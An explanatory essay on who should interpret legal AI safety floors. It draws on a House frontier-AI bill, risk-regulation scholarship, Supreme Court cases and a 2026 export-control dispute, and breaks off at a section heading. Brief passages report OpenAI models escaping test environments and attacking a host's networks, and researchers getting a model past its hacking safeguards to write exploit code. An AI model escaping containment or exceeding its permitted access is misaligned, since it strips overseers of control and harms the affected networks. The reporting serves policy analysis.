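# Who should interpret AI safety floors: expert agencies, standards bodies, courts or legislatures

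## What a safety floor is and who might interpret it

An AI safety floor is a short list of harms from AI systems that the law forbids whichever party governs. The list is deliberately limited to harms that voters of every party want to prevent, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. The rest of AI policy, including jobs, copyright, children's use of chatbots and what a model may say about a politician, is left to ordinary politics, where rules change with the majority. Legislators can always set stricter rules than the floor, but not weaker ones.

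American politics in late 2026 helps show why people want a safety floor. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) point out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Donald Trump, a Republican, will still be president. Much of what the federal government now does about advanced models rests on executive practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a new Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which they think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A president can drop or repurpose such a practice without asking Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued for a statute in its comments on an early draft of a federal AI law. It wanted the government to address the security risks of the most advanced models in a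 transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way, but it thought Congress should not pass that draft as it stood.

A statute may not be enough for those who want the floor to last, because Congress can repeal it by the same procedure it used to pass it. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by putting it in a constitution. In the United States, that takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A temporary majority could not then scrap the protection to please an industry or rewrite it to punish opponents. But AI changes quickly, and a mistake in an entrenched text is hard to correct. Entrenchment also raises the stakes of interpretation, because when a party cannot amend the words, winning over whoever interprets them becomes the easier way to change what they require.

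Someone has to decide what a safety floor covers. A safety determination is an official decision that a given AI system, behaviour or risk does or does not fall under the floor, and interpretive authority is the legal power to make safety determinations that others must follow. Whoever holds this authority can fail in two ways. Partisan expansion is using the word "safety" to bring a value that the parties dispute under the floor without following the procedure for changing it. Hollowing out is reading the floor so narrowly, or applying it so weakly, that it no longer protects people.

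### The FRONTIER Act and its definition of catastrophic risk

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925), contains roughly the kind of definition a floor would need. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), names five other sponsors: the Democrats Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, and the Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin.

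The bill has not become law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as still pending in September. By December Trahan had produced a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues count as one of three serious frontier AI bills under consideration. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in many of the areas it covered, where California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The revised version does not override stronger state laws. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, it would be an ordinary statute that any later Congress could amend.

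In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must bring it about by one of three routes:

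- it provides assistance that is not publicly available in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model of this general type. Where a model works in combination with other software, the definition also excludes harm to which the model made no material contribution. The bill's definition of property excludes the loss of value of equity, so a stock-market crash alone would not meet the billion-dollar test.

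The definition applies only to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Several duties depend on this definition. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and submit to annual audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order if the risk were imminent.

A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from the office of Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a far looser test. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, and it defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to national security, national economic security, or "public health or safety". The definition has no casualty figure or list of routes to harm, so whoever applied it would have wide discretion in deciding which models qualify.

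### Why a fixed text still needs an interpreter

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked readers to imagine a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but its wording alone does not settle whether it applies to roller skates or toy cars.

The House definition is much more precise than Hart's rule, but it also contains terms that someone must interpret. It gives no figure for how probable a risk must be to be "material". An operator who clicks "approve" on every action a model proposes, without reading any of them, is exercising oversight of a kind, and somebody must decide whether it is "meaningful". If a pathogen made with a model's help killed people in forty cities over a year, it would be unclear whether that was a "single incident". Murder requires intent, so an official applying the second route would have to decide what it means for software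 to do something that would be murder if a person did it.

Even the bill's plain numbers need interpretation. The sponsors' digest, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists "50+" deaths or serious injuries, which most readers would take to include exactly fifty, but the bill requires at least fifty-one. The cross-references are less clear. Section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other provisions cite them by letter, such as "subsection (l)", and section 2 has no subsections. A sensible reader will take l, the twelfth letter, to mean the twelfth definition, but that is still an interpretation, and the computing threshold that brings a developer under the Act depends on it.

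The phrase most open to interpretation, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", comes from a neighbouring definition. Independent verifiers would judge the biggest developers against this standard, which means mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest people with the same test results could disagree about whether a model meets it, because one may care more about a faster search for new drugs and the other about a small chance of very many deaths.

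The definition may also become outdated. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold by regulation and would have to review it at least every two years, but the July text does not give the official power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the definition, even if the official applies it faithfully.

### The candidates

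Five kinds of body could hold interpretive authority, and the July text has some work for each of them.

An expert agency is a government body of specialists that applies a statute. In the United States, the president usually nominates its heads and the Senate confirms them. For some agencies, Congress has enacted removal protection, which means the president may dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The closest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this officer, which is odd because every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs a presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, attributes the difference to an earlier draft, in which the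 Secretary appointed a director to do broadly the same job.

A standards body is a usually private organisation that writes technical specifications that law may adopt. Its members choose the committees that write them, and its own rules govern how people leave those committees. Developers would bring in these specifications through their frameworks, which must explain how they incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry practice.

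A private verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), is a body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately. Its owners or directors hire and dismiss its staff, and the government's power over it comes from the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, among other things, a change compromised the IVO's independence from the AI industry. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would each have to retain an IVO.

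A court is a judge or panel of judges that settles disputes parties bring to it. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. They then serve for life unless they step down or Congress impeaches and removes them. Federal courts in Washington would review the Secretary's emergency orders.

A legislature is an assembly that makes law. Voters elect its members and can replace them at the next election, and in Congress two-thirds of a chamber can expel a member sooner. Congress would write the definition itself and then receive regular reports on the IVO market and the use of the emergency power.

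### Three proposals

Suppose that each of the following comes before whoever holds the authority.

Under proposal (a), election misinformation counts as a catastrophic risk because it could lead to mass violence. A model might produce false reports of a stolen vote, people might believe them, and crowds might clash, leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. That would meet the casualty threshold, but the harm doesn't fit easily under any of the routes. A false report is not a weapon or a cyberattack, and a model that writes one at a user's request has not evaded anyone's control. A supporter would have to stretch a route, perhaps by treating incitement as a form of assault. The argument would be much easier to make under Warner's wording, "public health or safety". A separate bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, covers part of the subject. It would ban distributing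 materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates with intent to influence an election or raise money. By June the bill had been introduced but had not advanced further, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills.

Proposal (b) treats political bias in a model as a safety defect. The case for it relies on a broader meaning of "safety" than preventing deaths or property damage. Millions of people consult these models, and a biased one could distort a democracy's decisions. Either party could make this argument. A Republican official might object to a model that treats Democratic candidates more favorably, and a Democratic official to one whose owner has tuned it to the right. They would also disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. Officials might try to address bias through the minimum requirements for developers'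 frameworks, which the Under Secretary would review every year, although the bill limits those frameworks to catastrophic risk.

Proposal (c) would add to the floor a newly discovered route by which a model could cause mass death. Suppose hospitals across a country rely on one frontier model to set drug doses, and researchers find a fault that could make it overdose hundreds of patients in a night, in a pattern the doctors approving the doses would not notice. The case involves no weapon or loss of control. It is not murder, because the error is unintended, and the bill's list does not include manslaughter. People in both parties would presumably still want the floor to cover it. But the rulemaking section of the July text does not let the Under Secretary add a route. The powers it grants concern frameworks, IVO licences, reporting procedures, coverage thresholds and what counts as a significant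 modification. An interpreter with enough freedom to add the hospital case unaided might well be able to add election misinformation too.

In August 2026, within weeks of the bill's introduction, Subramanyam was seeking new language on how developers contain their models during testing. He did so after OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that he wanted the committee to take up the bill in September.

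## The separate questions inside a safety determination

An official who declares an AI system safe or unsafe answers four questions, even if the declaration mentions only one. An example of such a system is the hospital model from proposal (c), which could overdose hundreds of patients in a night.

The question of scope is which harms count. Proposals (a) and (b) both try to widen it, by adding election misinformation and political bias. The question of fact is how likely the fault is to appear and how many patients it would kill. The threshold question is how much of that risk people should have to accept, given that the model may also prevent mistakes that tired doctors make. The question of application is whether this case falls under the rule as written, for instance whether overdoses in thirty hospitals on the same night are a "single incident".

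Engineers and pharmacologists can answer the question of fact better than anyone else. They can also help with application, since a person who does not know how the software works will struggle to judge whether a doctor was really overseeing it. But their expertise does not cover the legal meaning of "single incident". On scope and threshold, they can describe the consequences of each choice, but technical knowledge is not enough to determine which choice is right. For example, an expert may know that a fault will kill one patient in 100,000 and still not know whether that is too many.

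It would be convenient to give the facts to experts and everything else to elected politicians. Unfortunately, value judgements also enter the factual work.

### Trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be put to scientists but science cannot answer them. He started from the premise that many political disputes depend on a question of fact, such as whether a very small dose of radiation does harm. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose regulators then accepted, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Testing this directly with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.

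Weinberg's next premise is that when nobody can run the experiment, scientists have to extrapolate, and the evidence does not fully determine how. He thought a scientist's opinion then carries less weight than it does on a settled scientific question. He wanted scientists to make clear where the science ends. Adversarial hearings could then deal with the questions of fact that science cannot answer, and the political process could decide which values to follow.

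Another of his examples is closer to AI. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by tracing how failures of individual parts could combine, and they might arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. They cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. They would also have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check the figure by observation. Anyone who estimates the chance that a frontier model will cause mass deaths faces both problems with less evidence, because reactor engineers had test records for parts such as transistors and control-rod bearings.

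*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to *Minerva* with the same title as Weinberg's essay in that journal, accepted his distinction but objected that he had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for a safety floor because better tests may show whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but no test will show how much risk is acceptable. Experts could reasonably take over more of the first question as the tests improve.

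### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements even when they can run the experiment. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
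4. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want much stronger evidence that the drug was harmless than that the buckles were sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose evaluators ask novices to complete one step in making a pathogen. With a model's help they succeed in 6 of 20 attempts, and without it in 3 of 20. The difference could easily be due to chance. Two evaluators can report this result differently without either making a statistical mistake. One who mostly fears missing a dangerous model will report that the model seems to help, while one who mostly fears holding back a harmless model will report that the trial found no clear effect.

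Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for the evaluators, who should publish the 6 and the 3. But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that 70% is about right, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough.

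In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that such decisions affect the data before anyone calculates a probability from them. She discussed a study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Several groups of pathologists later examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were hard to classify. Counting the borderline cases makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes missing a carcinogen more likely.

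In her later work, Douglas argued that values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not replace evidence. Where the evidence is overwhelming, people with very different values will reach the same finding. Inductive risk matters most when the evidence is thin, as it often is for a newly trained model.

### The science charade

Weinberg hoped that scientists would say where their science ended. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that American agencies had done the opposite for decades. In what she called the science charade, agencies exaggerate the role of science in setting a standard and so avoid answering for their policy choices.

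Wagner's first premise is that science and policy alternate throughout a safety determination. For example, an agency may want to know what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water gives people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. It has to decide whether to count every tumour in the test animals or only the malignant ones, which is largely a policy choice, although the counting itself is science. The agency must then choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low doses from the effect of high ones, and decide how much more sensitive people are than mice. Science narrows the options for both decisions but does not settle either. How much water an adult drinks is a scientific question, and so is the range of plausible models for how the body absorbs the chemical, but picking one of those models is a policy choice.

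These choices can greatly change a risk estimate. Wagner cites a risk assessment of saccharin, the artificial sweetener, in which estimates for the same exposure ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, mainly because they used different extrapolation models.

Her second premise is that only people with scientific training can easily tell which steps are scientific and which are political. To an outsider, the choice of a low-dose model looks like a technical detail. Agencies have good reasons not to point out that the choice is political, because doing so invites political opposition and makes the standard harder to defend in court. Wagner concluded that agencies will tend to present the whole standard as science, and thought that virtually every toxics rule since the late 1970s showed signs of this.

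Wagner distinguished unintentional, intentional and premeditated forms of the charade. In the unintentional form, officials hand the job to agency scientists, who fill the gaps with their own values and sincerely regard the result as scientific judgement. So a team whose members share the same politics could expand a safety floor in a partisan way without noticing, and without anyone being dishonest. Wagner relied heavily on agencies' published explanations for their rules, so her evidence is stronger on whether they left policy choices unexplained than on why. But an outsider who wants to challenge a choice is at a disadvantage whether or not the agency hid it on purpose.

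### The benzene case

American courts have interpreted such safety language in two major cases. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without direct evidence of leukaemia at the old limit. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

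The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant risk". Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

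The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. The saccharin estimates cover almost exactly the same range. An agency could place the same sweetener at the harmless end or the dangerous end by choosing a different low-dose model, and that choice would appear to be a matter of toxicology.

The benzene record also shows that how large a risk seems can depend on the period over which it is measured. One industry witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most one death a year for every 90,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, it is at most about one worker in 2,000, which is within a factor of two of the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. Arithmetic can't settle whether to measure the risk over a year or a career.

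In a footnote, Stevens agreed with Thurgood Marshall's dissent that, although the agency needs substantial evidence for the size of a risk, calling it "significant" is largely a matter of policy. Two other justices joined that part of the lead opinion and three joined Marshall's dissent, so seven of the nine accepted the point. Stevens also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. This is a legal answer to the problem of inductive risk because it lets the agency choose, within limits, which error it would rather make.

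In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a finding of significant risk.

### Whitman v. American Trucking

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA revised its standards for ozone and fine particles, and trucking companies and others sued. A lower court sent the standards back because the agency had not intelligibly explained how much pollution was too much.

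The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001) reversed that part of the ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion defined "requisite" as sufficient but not more than necessary, and barred the EPA from considering the cost of compliance when it set the standards. The opinion also held that Congress did not have to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much, even though the parties challenging the standards argued that ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. If they were right, research could not identify a harmless level above zero, and somebody would have to choose the limit.

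In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer explained why the word "safe" can require different levels of protection. People call football equipment safe although it carries a risk they would never tolerate in drinking water. Breyer thought the EPA could consider how much of a particular risk the public ordinarily tolerates.

In both cases the justices ruled on which considerations the agency had to weigh or ignore but left the choice of a number to the agency, so the risk of a science charade remained. *Shifting Sands* (Coglianese and Marchant, 2004) argues that the EPA used scientific language to avoid giving consistent reasons for the standards at issue in *Whitman*. It attributes this partly to the law, because an agency that may not discuss costs openly has little choice but to describe its stopping point as a scientific one. Both law professors had opposed the EPA's position in the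 litigation. Marchant once represented the trucking associations, and Coglianese was counsel on a brief to the Supreme Court. The lower court upheld the standards in 2002.

### Thresholds that nearly everyone shares

A defender of expert agencies can accept all of this and still reply that some thresholds are not politically contested. For example, no major party argues that a one-in-ten chance of a nerve-gas attack is acceptable. If Republicans and Democrats both regard a risk as intolerable, an expert who applies that threshold is making a value judgement without taking a political side, much like a structural engineer who condemns a bridge.

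Some evidence supports this. March Sadowitz, a researcher at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, describes an earlier survey in which regulators fairly consistently acted on risks of one in 1,000. For smaller risks, their decisions also depended on factors such as the number of people exposed and the cost of control. Stevens's two figures would also suggest agreement at the extremes and disagreement in the middle.

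The reply works well for a floor that covers only extreme risks, which is a reason to keep the floor short. It is weaker where the facts are uncertain. Two officials may agree that a risk of one in 1,000 is too high but disagree about whether a model's risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and their values may influence which estimate they believe. Agreement on a threshold for one kind of harm also doesn't imply agreement on a threshold for another. Voters who agree about nerve gas have not necessarily agreed about election misinformation, so an expert who uses the same threshold for both has made a decision about scope.

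### A worked example: "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

The July text of the U.S. House bill would have private verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each, instead of setting a fixed threshold. The natural way to do this is to multiply the magnitude of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals.

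Suppose a hypothetical model has an expected benefit of $20 billion but might cause one catastrophe, with 50,000 deaths and $500 billion in property damage. If the verifier values each death at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the deaths add $500 billion and the total harm is $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 3%, which makes it $30 billion. The break-even point is 2%. Verifiers who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 3% disagree about a fact, though Weinberg would probably have called it trans-scientific.

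Verifiers who agree that the probability is 1% can still reach different results if their values differ. One might think $10 million per death is far too low and use $50 million, which raises the harm to $3 trillion and the expected harm to $30 billion, so the model fails. Another might keep the $10 million but be averse to risk, and count each dollar of catastrophic loss three times because a society recovers from many small losses more easily than from one huge one. The model also fails under that weighting.

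| What the verifier assumes | Chance of catastrophe | Value per death | Weight on catastrophic loss | Weighted expected harm | Result against $20 billion of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | $10 million | 1 | $10 billion | Pass |
| Higher probability | 3% | $10 million | 1 | $30 billion | Fail |
| Deaths weigh more | 1% | $50 million | 1 | $30 billion | Fail |
| Risk aversion | 1% | $10 million | 3 | $30 billion | Fail |

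All three failures have the same total, $30 billion. A reader who saw only that figure could not tell whether the verifier had found a more dangerous model or cared more about catastrophes. This would allow a science charade, in which a verifier quietly uses a lower value per death to pass a risky model or a higher one to fail a safer model. To prevent this, verifiers would have to publish the probability and the weights separately.

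The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, but its list of definitions omits the test's other term, "anticipated benefits", which might include faster drug discovery, convenience for users, or the developer's profits. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, but the definitions do not stop a verifier from counting a rise in the developer's share price as a benefit. The catastrophic risk that the benefits must outweigh excludes lesser harms, such as an accident that kills 40 people.

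Because risk is weighed against benefits, the acceptable risk grows as the model becomes more useful. If the expected benefit of the invented model were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, a verifier using the original weights could approve it with any chance of catastrophe below 20%.

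## Telling partisan expansion from legitimate updating

A verifier who quietly changes the value assigned to a life changes what the floor requires, but is not necessarily being partisan. Interpreters will also face dangers the drafters did not foresee, and a critic can call almost any new reading a power grab. That accusation is useful only if it has a definition that people would also apply to officials of their own party.

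### Three marks

A reading of the floor is a partisan expansion if it has all of these marks:

1. Kind: the reading adds a harm that differs in kind from those the floor names.
2. Party: support for adding the harm depends on which party governs.
3. Procedure: the addition bypasses the procedure for changing the floor.

Deciding whether a harm is of the right kind requires the most judgement. A long enough chain of events can link almost anything to deaths, so a possible death isn't enough. A practical test is whether an official can identify the harm without first taking a side on something the parties dispute. Officials don't need a political opinion to recognise a nerve-gas attack. But an official who wants to stop false claims about an election has to decide which claims are false, and the parties may disagree about that.

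Researchers can look for evidence that an addition is partisan by checking who sponsors and votes for it, and whether those people change their minds when the presidency changes hands.

The procedure for changing a floor depends on its text. Under the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary who wants to raise the computing threshold must publish a proposal, take comments, and publish a final rule that takes effect at least 180 days later. An official who announced a new route to catastrophe in a letter to a developer would be bypassing Congress.

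Legitimate updating uses the floor's own procedure, usually to add a danger of the same kind as those it already covers. An honest error is a mistake about the facts, such as blocking a harmless model because of a faulty test. Officials who make honest errors are likely to correct them when they see better evidence, and over the years their errors are likely to hurt allies of both parties.

Hollowing out a safety floor removes protection instead of adding to the harms it covers. An official can do this while following the procedure, for instance by raising the computing threshold until it covers almost no models. But the July text says the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, so someone could challenge an absurdly high one. The US and UK AI safety institutes changed their names in 2025, but a name change is weak evidence of hollowing out unless we know what happened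 to the work.

### The reversal test

Outsiders can use these marks to judge a reading. Its supporters can also ask whether they would accept it if their opponents were applying it. For a Democrat who wants to treat election misinformation as a safety matter, that means imagining a Republican appointee deciding what counts as misinformation, and for a Republican who wants to treat political bias as a safety defect, it means imagining a Democratic appointee deciding what a neutral answer is.

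People may not answer honestly, since saying yes has no consequences for them. One remedy is to delay the reading from taking effect until after the next presidential election, because its supporters cannot be sure beforehand who will apply it. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays changes in congressional pay until after the next House election. But a delay would be a bad idea if the danger were urgent, and the most serious additions to a safety floor may well be urgent.

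The test can also give wrong results. A bad reading could pass because both parties accept a power that protects incumbents from newcomers, and a good one could fail because its supporters think their opponents are too incompetent to apply it. The test is therefore better for flagging proposals that need closer scrutiny than for deciding whether to accept them.

### The marks applied to the three proposals

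Proposal (a), which counts election misinformation as a catastrophic risk, differs in kind from what the House bill names. The predicted deaths would be real, but to prevent them officials would have to restrict political speech before anyone knew whether a riot would follow. It is less clear whether support depends on party. Democratic and Republican senators have jointly sponsored the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, so a narrow ban on faked recordings of candidates has some support in both parties, but a general power over false claims about elections would probably lack it. If an official adopted the proposal by reading one of the bill's routes too broadly, it would also bypass Congress and so have all three marks. If Congress passed the narrow ban as a separate law, the ban would raise none of these problems for the floor.

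Proposal (b), which treats political bias as a safety defect, is the clearest case of partisan expansion among the three, because nobody can identify the harm without first taking a political side. Either party could support the idea while its own appointees measured the bias, then oppose it after losing an election. An official who added political neutrality to the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks would also be changing the floor without the power to do so.

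Proposal (c), the faulty hospital model, is different because counting the victims doesn't require taking a political side, and support for adding it would probably not depend on party. But an Under Secretary who added it alone would still be bypassing Congress. That would be overreach, and a court might strike it down, but it would not be partisan. Congress should amend the list itself, and a well-designed floor would let it do so quickly when both parties agree.

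### China's requirements for generative AI

China has gone much further than proposal (b) in treating political content as a matter of safety. Its current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). According to the introduction, new risks make it urgent to establish "safety baselines", a term close to "safety floors". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the English title may seem narrower than the Chinese one.

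The standard draws on a technical document of February 2024 that, by CSET's count, names more than 30 safety risks. Many countries would recognise some of them, such as leaks of personal information, algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, but others are political. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of an earlier draft, points to guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. A companion draft on training data, also translated by CSET, lists content that violates "the Socialist Core Values Concept" first among its risks. In a third draft, on labelling training data, safety includes both physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule, according to CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*.

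This does not meet the definition of partisan expansion, even though the political risks plainly differ in kind from physical dangers. One party always governs, so nobody can observe whether support would change with the government. The state's own standards authorities also issued the document, so they bypassed nothing. The marks can show that someone has added politics to an existing floor, but not that the floor included politics from the start. The reversal test does better here, since it is hard to imagine the Party accepting a rule against criticising the government if someone else governed.

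### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers. According to the law firm DWT (2025), it was one of the orders that accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan.

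The order regulates political values openly, as a condition of federal purchases, and doesn't call them safety. It is therefore not a partisan expansion of a safety floor, even though support for it depends heavily on party. A later president can revoke it unilaterally, and voters who dislike it know its purpose and who is responsible for it. If an official wrote the same two principles into the safety conditions for releasing a model to the public, that would be a partisan expansion.

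The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding control over what models say before allowing their release, but it gives no example of this. Republicans could raise a similar worry about Joe Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which had a section on equity and civil rights.

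### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he feared it would stifle innovation. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to set up classified testing in consultation with the Commerce Department. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of models.

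A week later, on 9 June, the AI company Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the news reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

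At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence before the company could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

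Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a copy of his letter seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company had heard about the bypass only verbally.

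The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter restricted foreigners from all countries. It also casts doubt on whether typing a question into a model and reading the answer counts as an export at all. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

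On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests than before. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company had promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

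The government never published the letter, although the news agency Bloomberg did on 16 June. It also hasn't published the technical findings behind the letter, or a standard other developers could use to judge whether their own models risk the same treatment. The framework for the voluntary reviews is also secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it, and on 30 October the government listed 30 records, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, but withheld every page, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Some large companies have read the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it covers only cyberattacks and similar dangers or also contains something like proposal (b).

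### Two readings of the order

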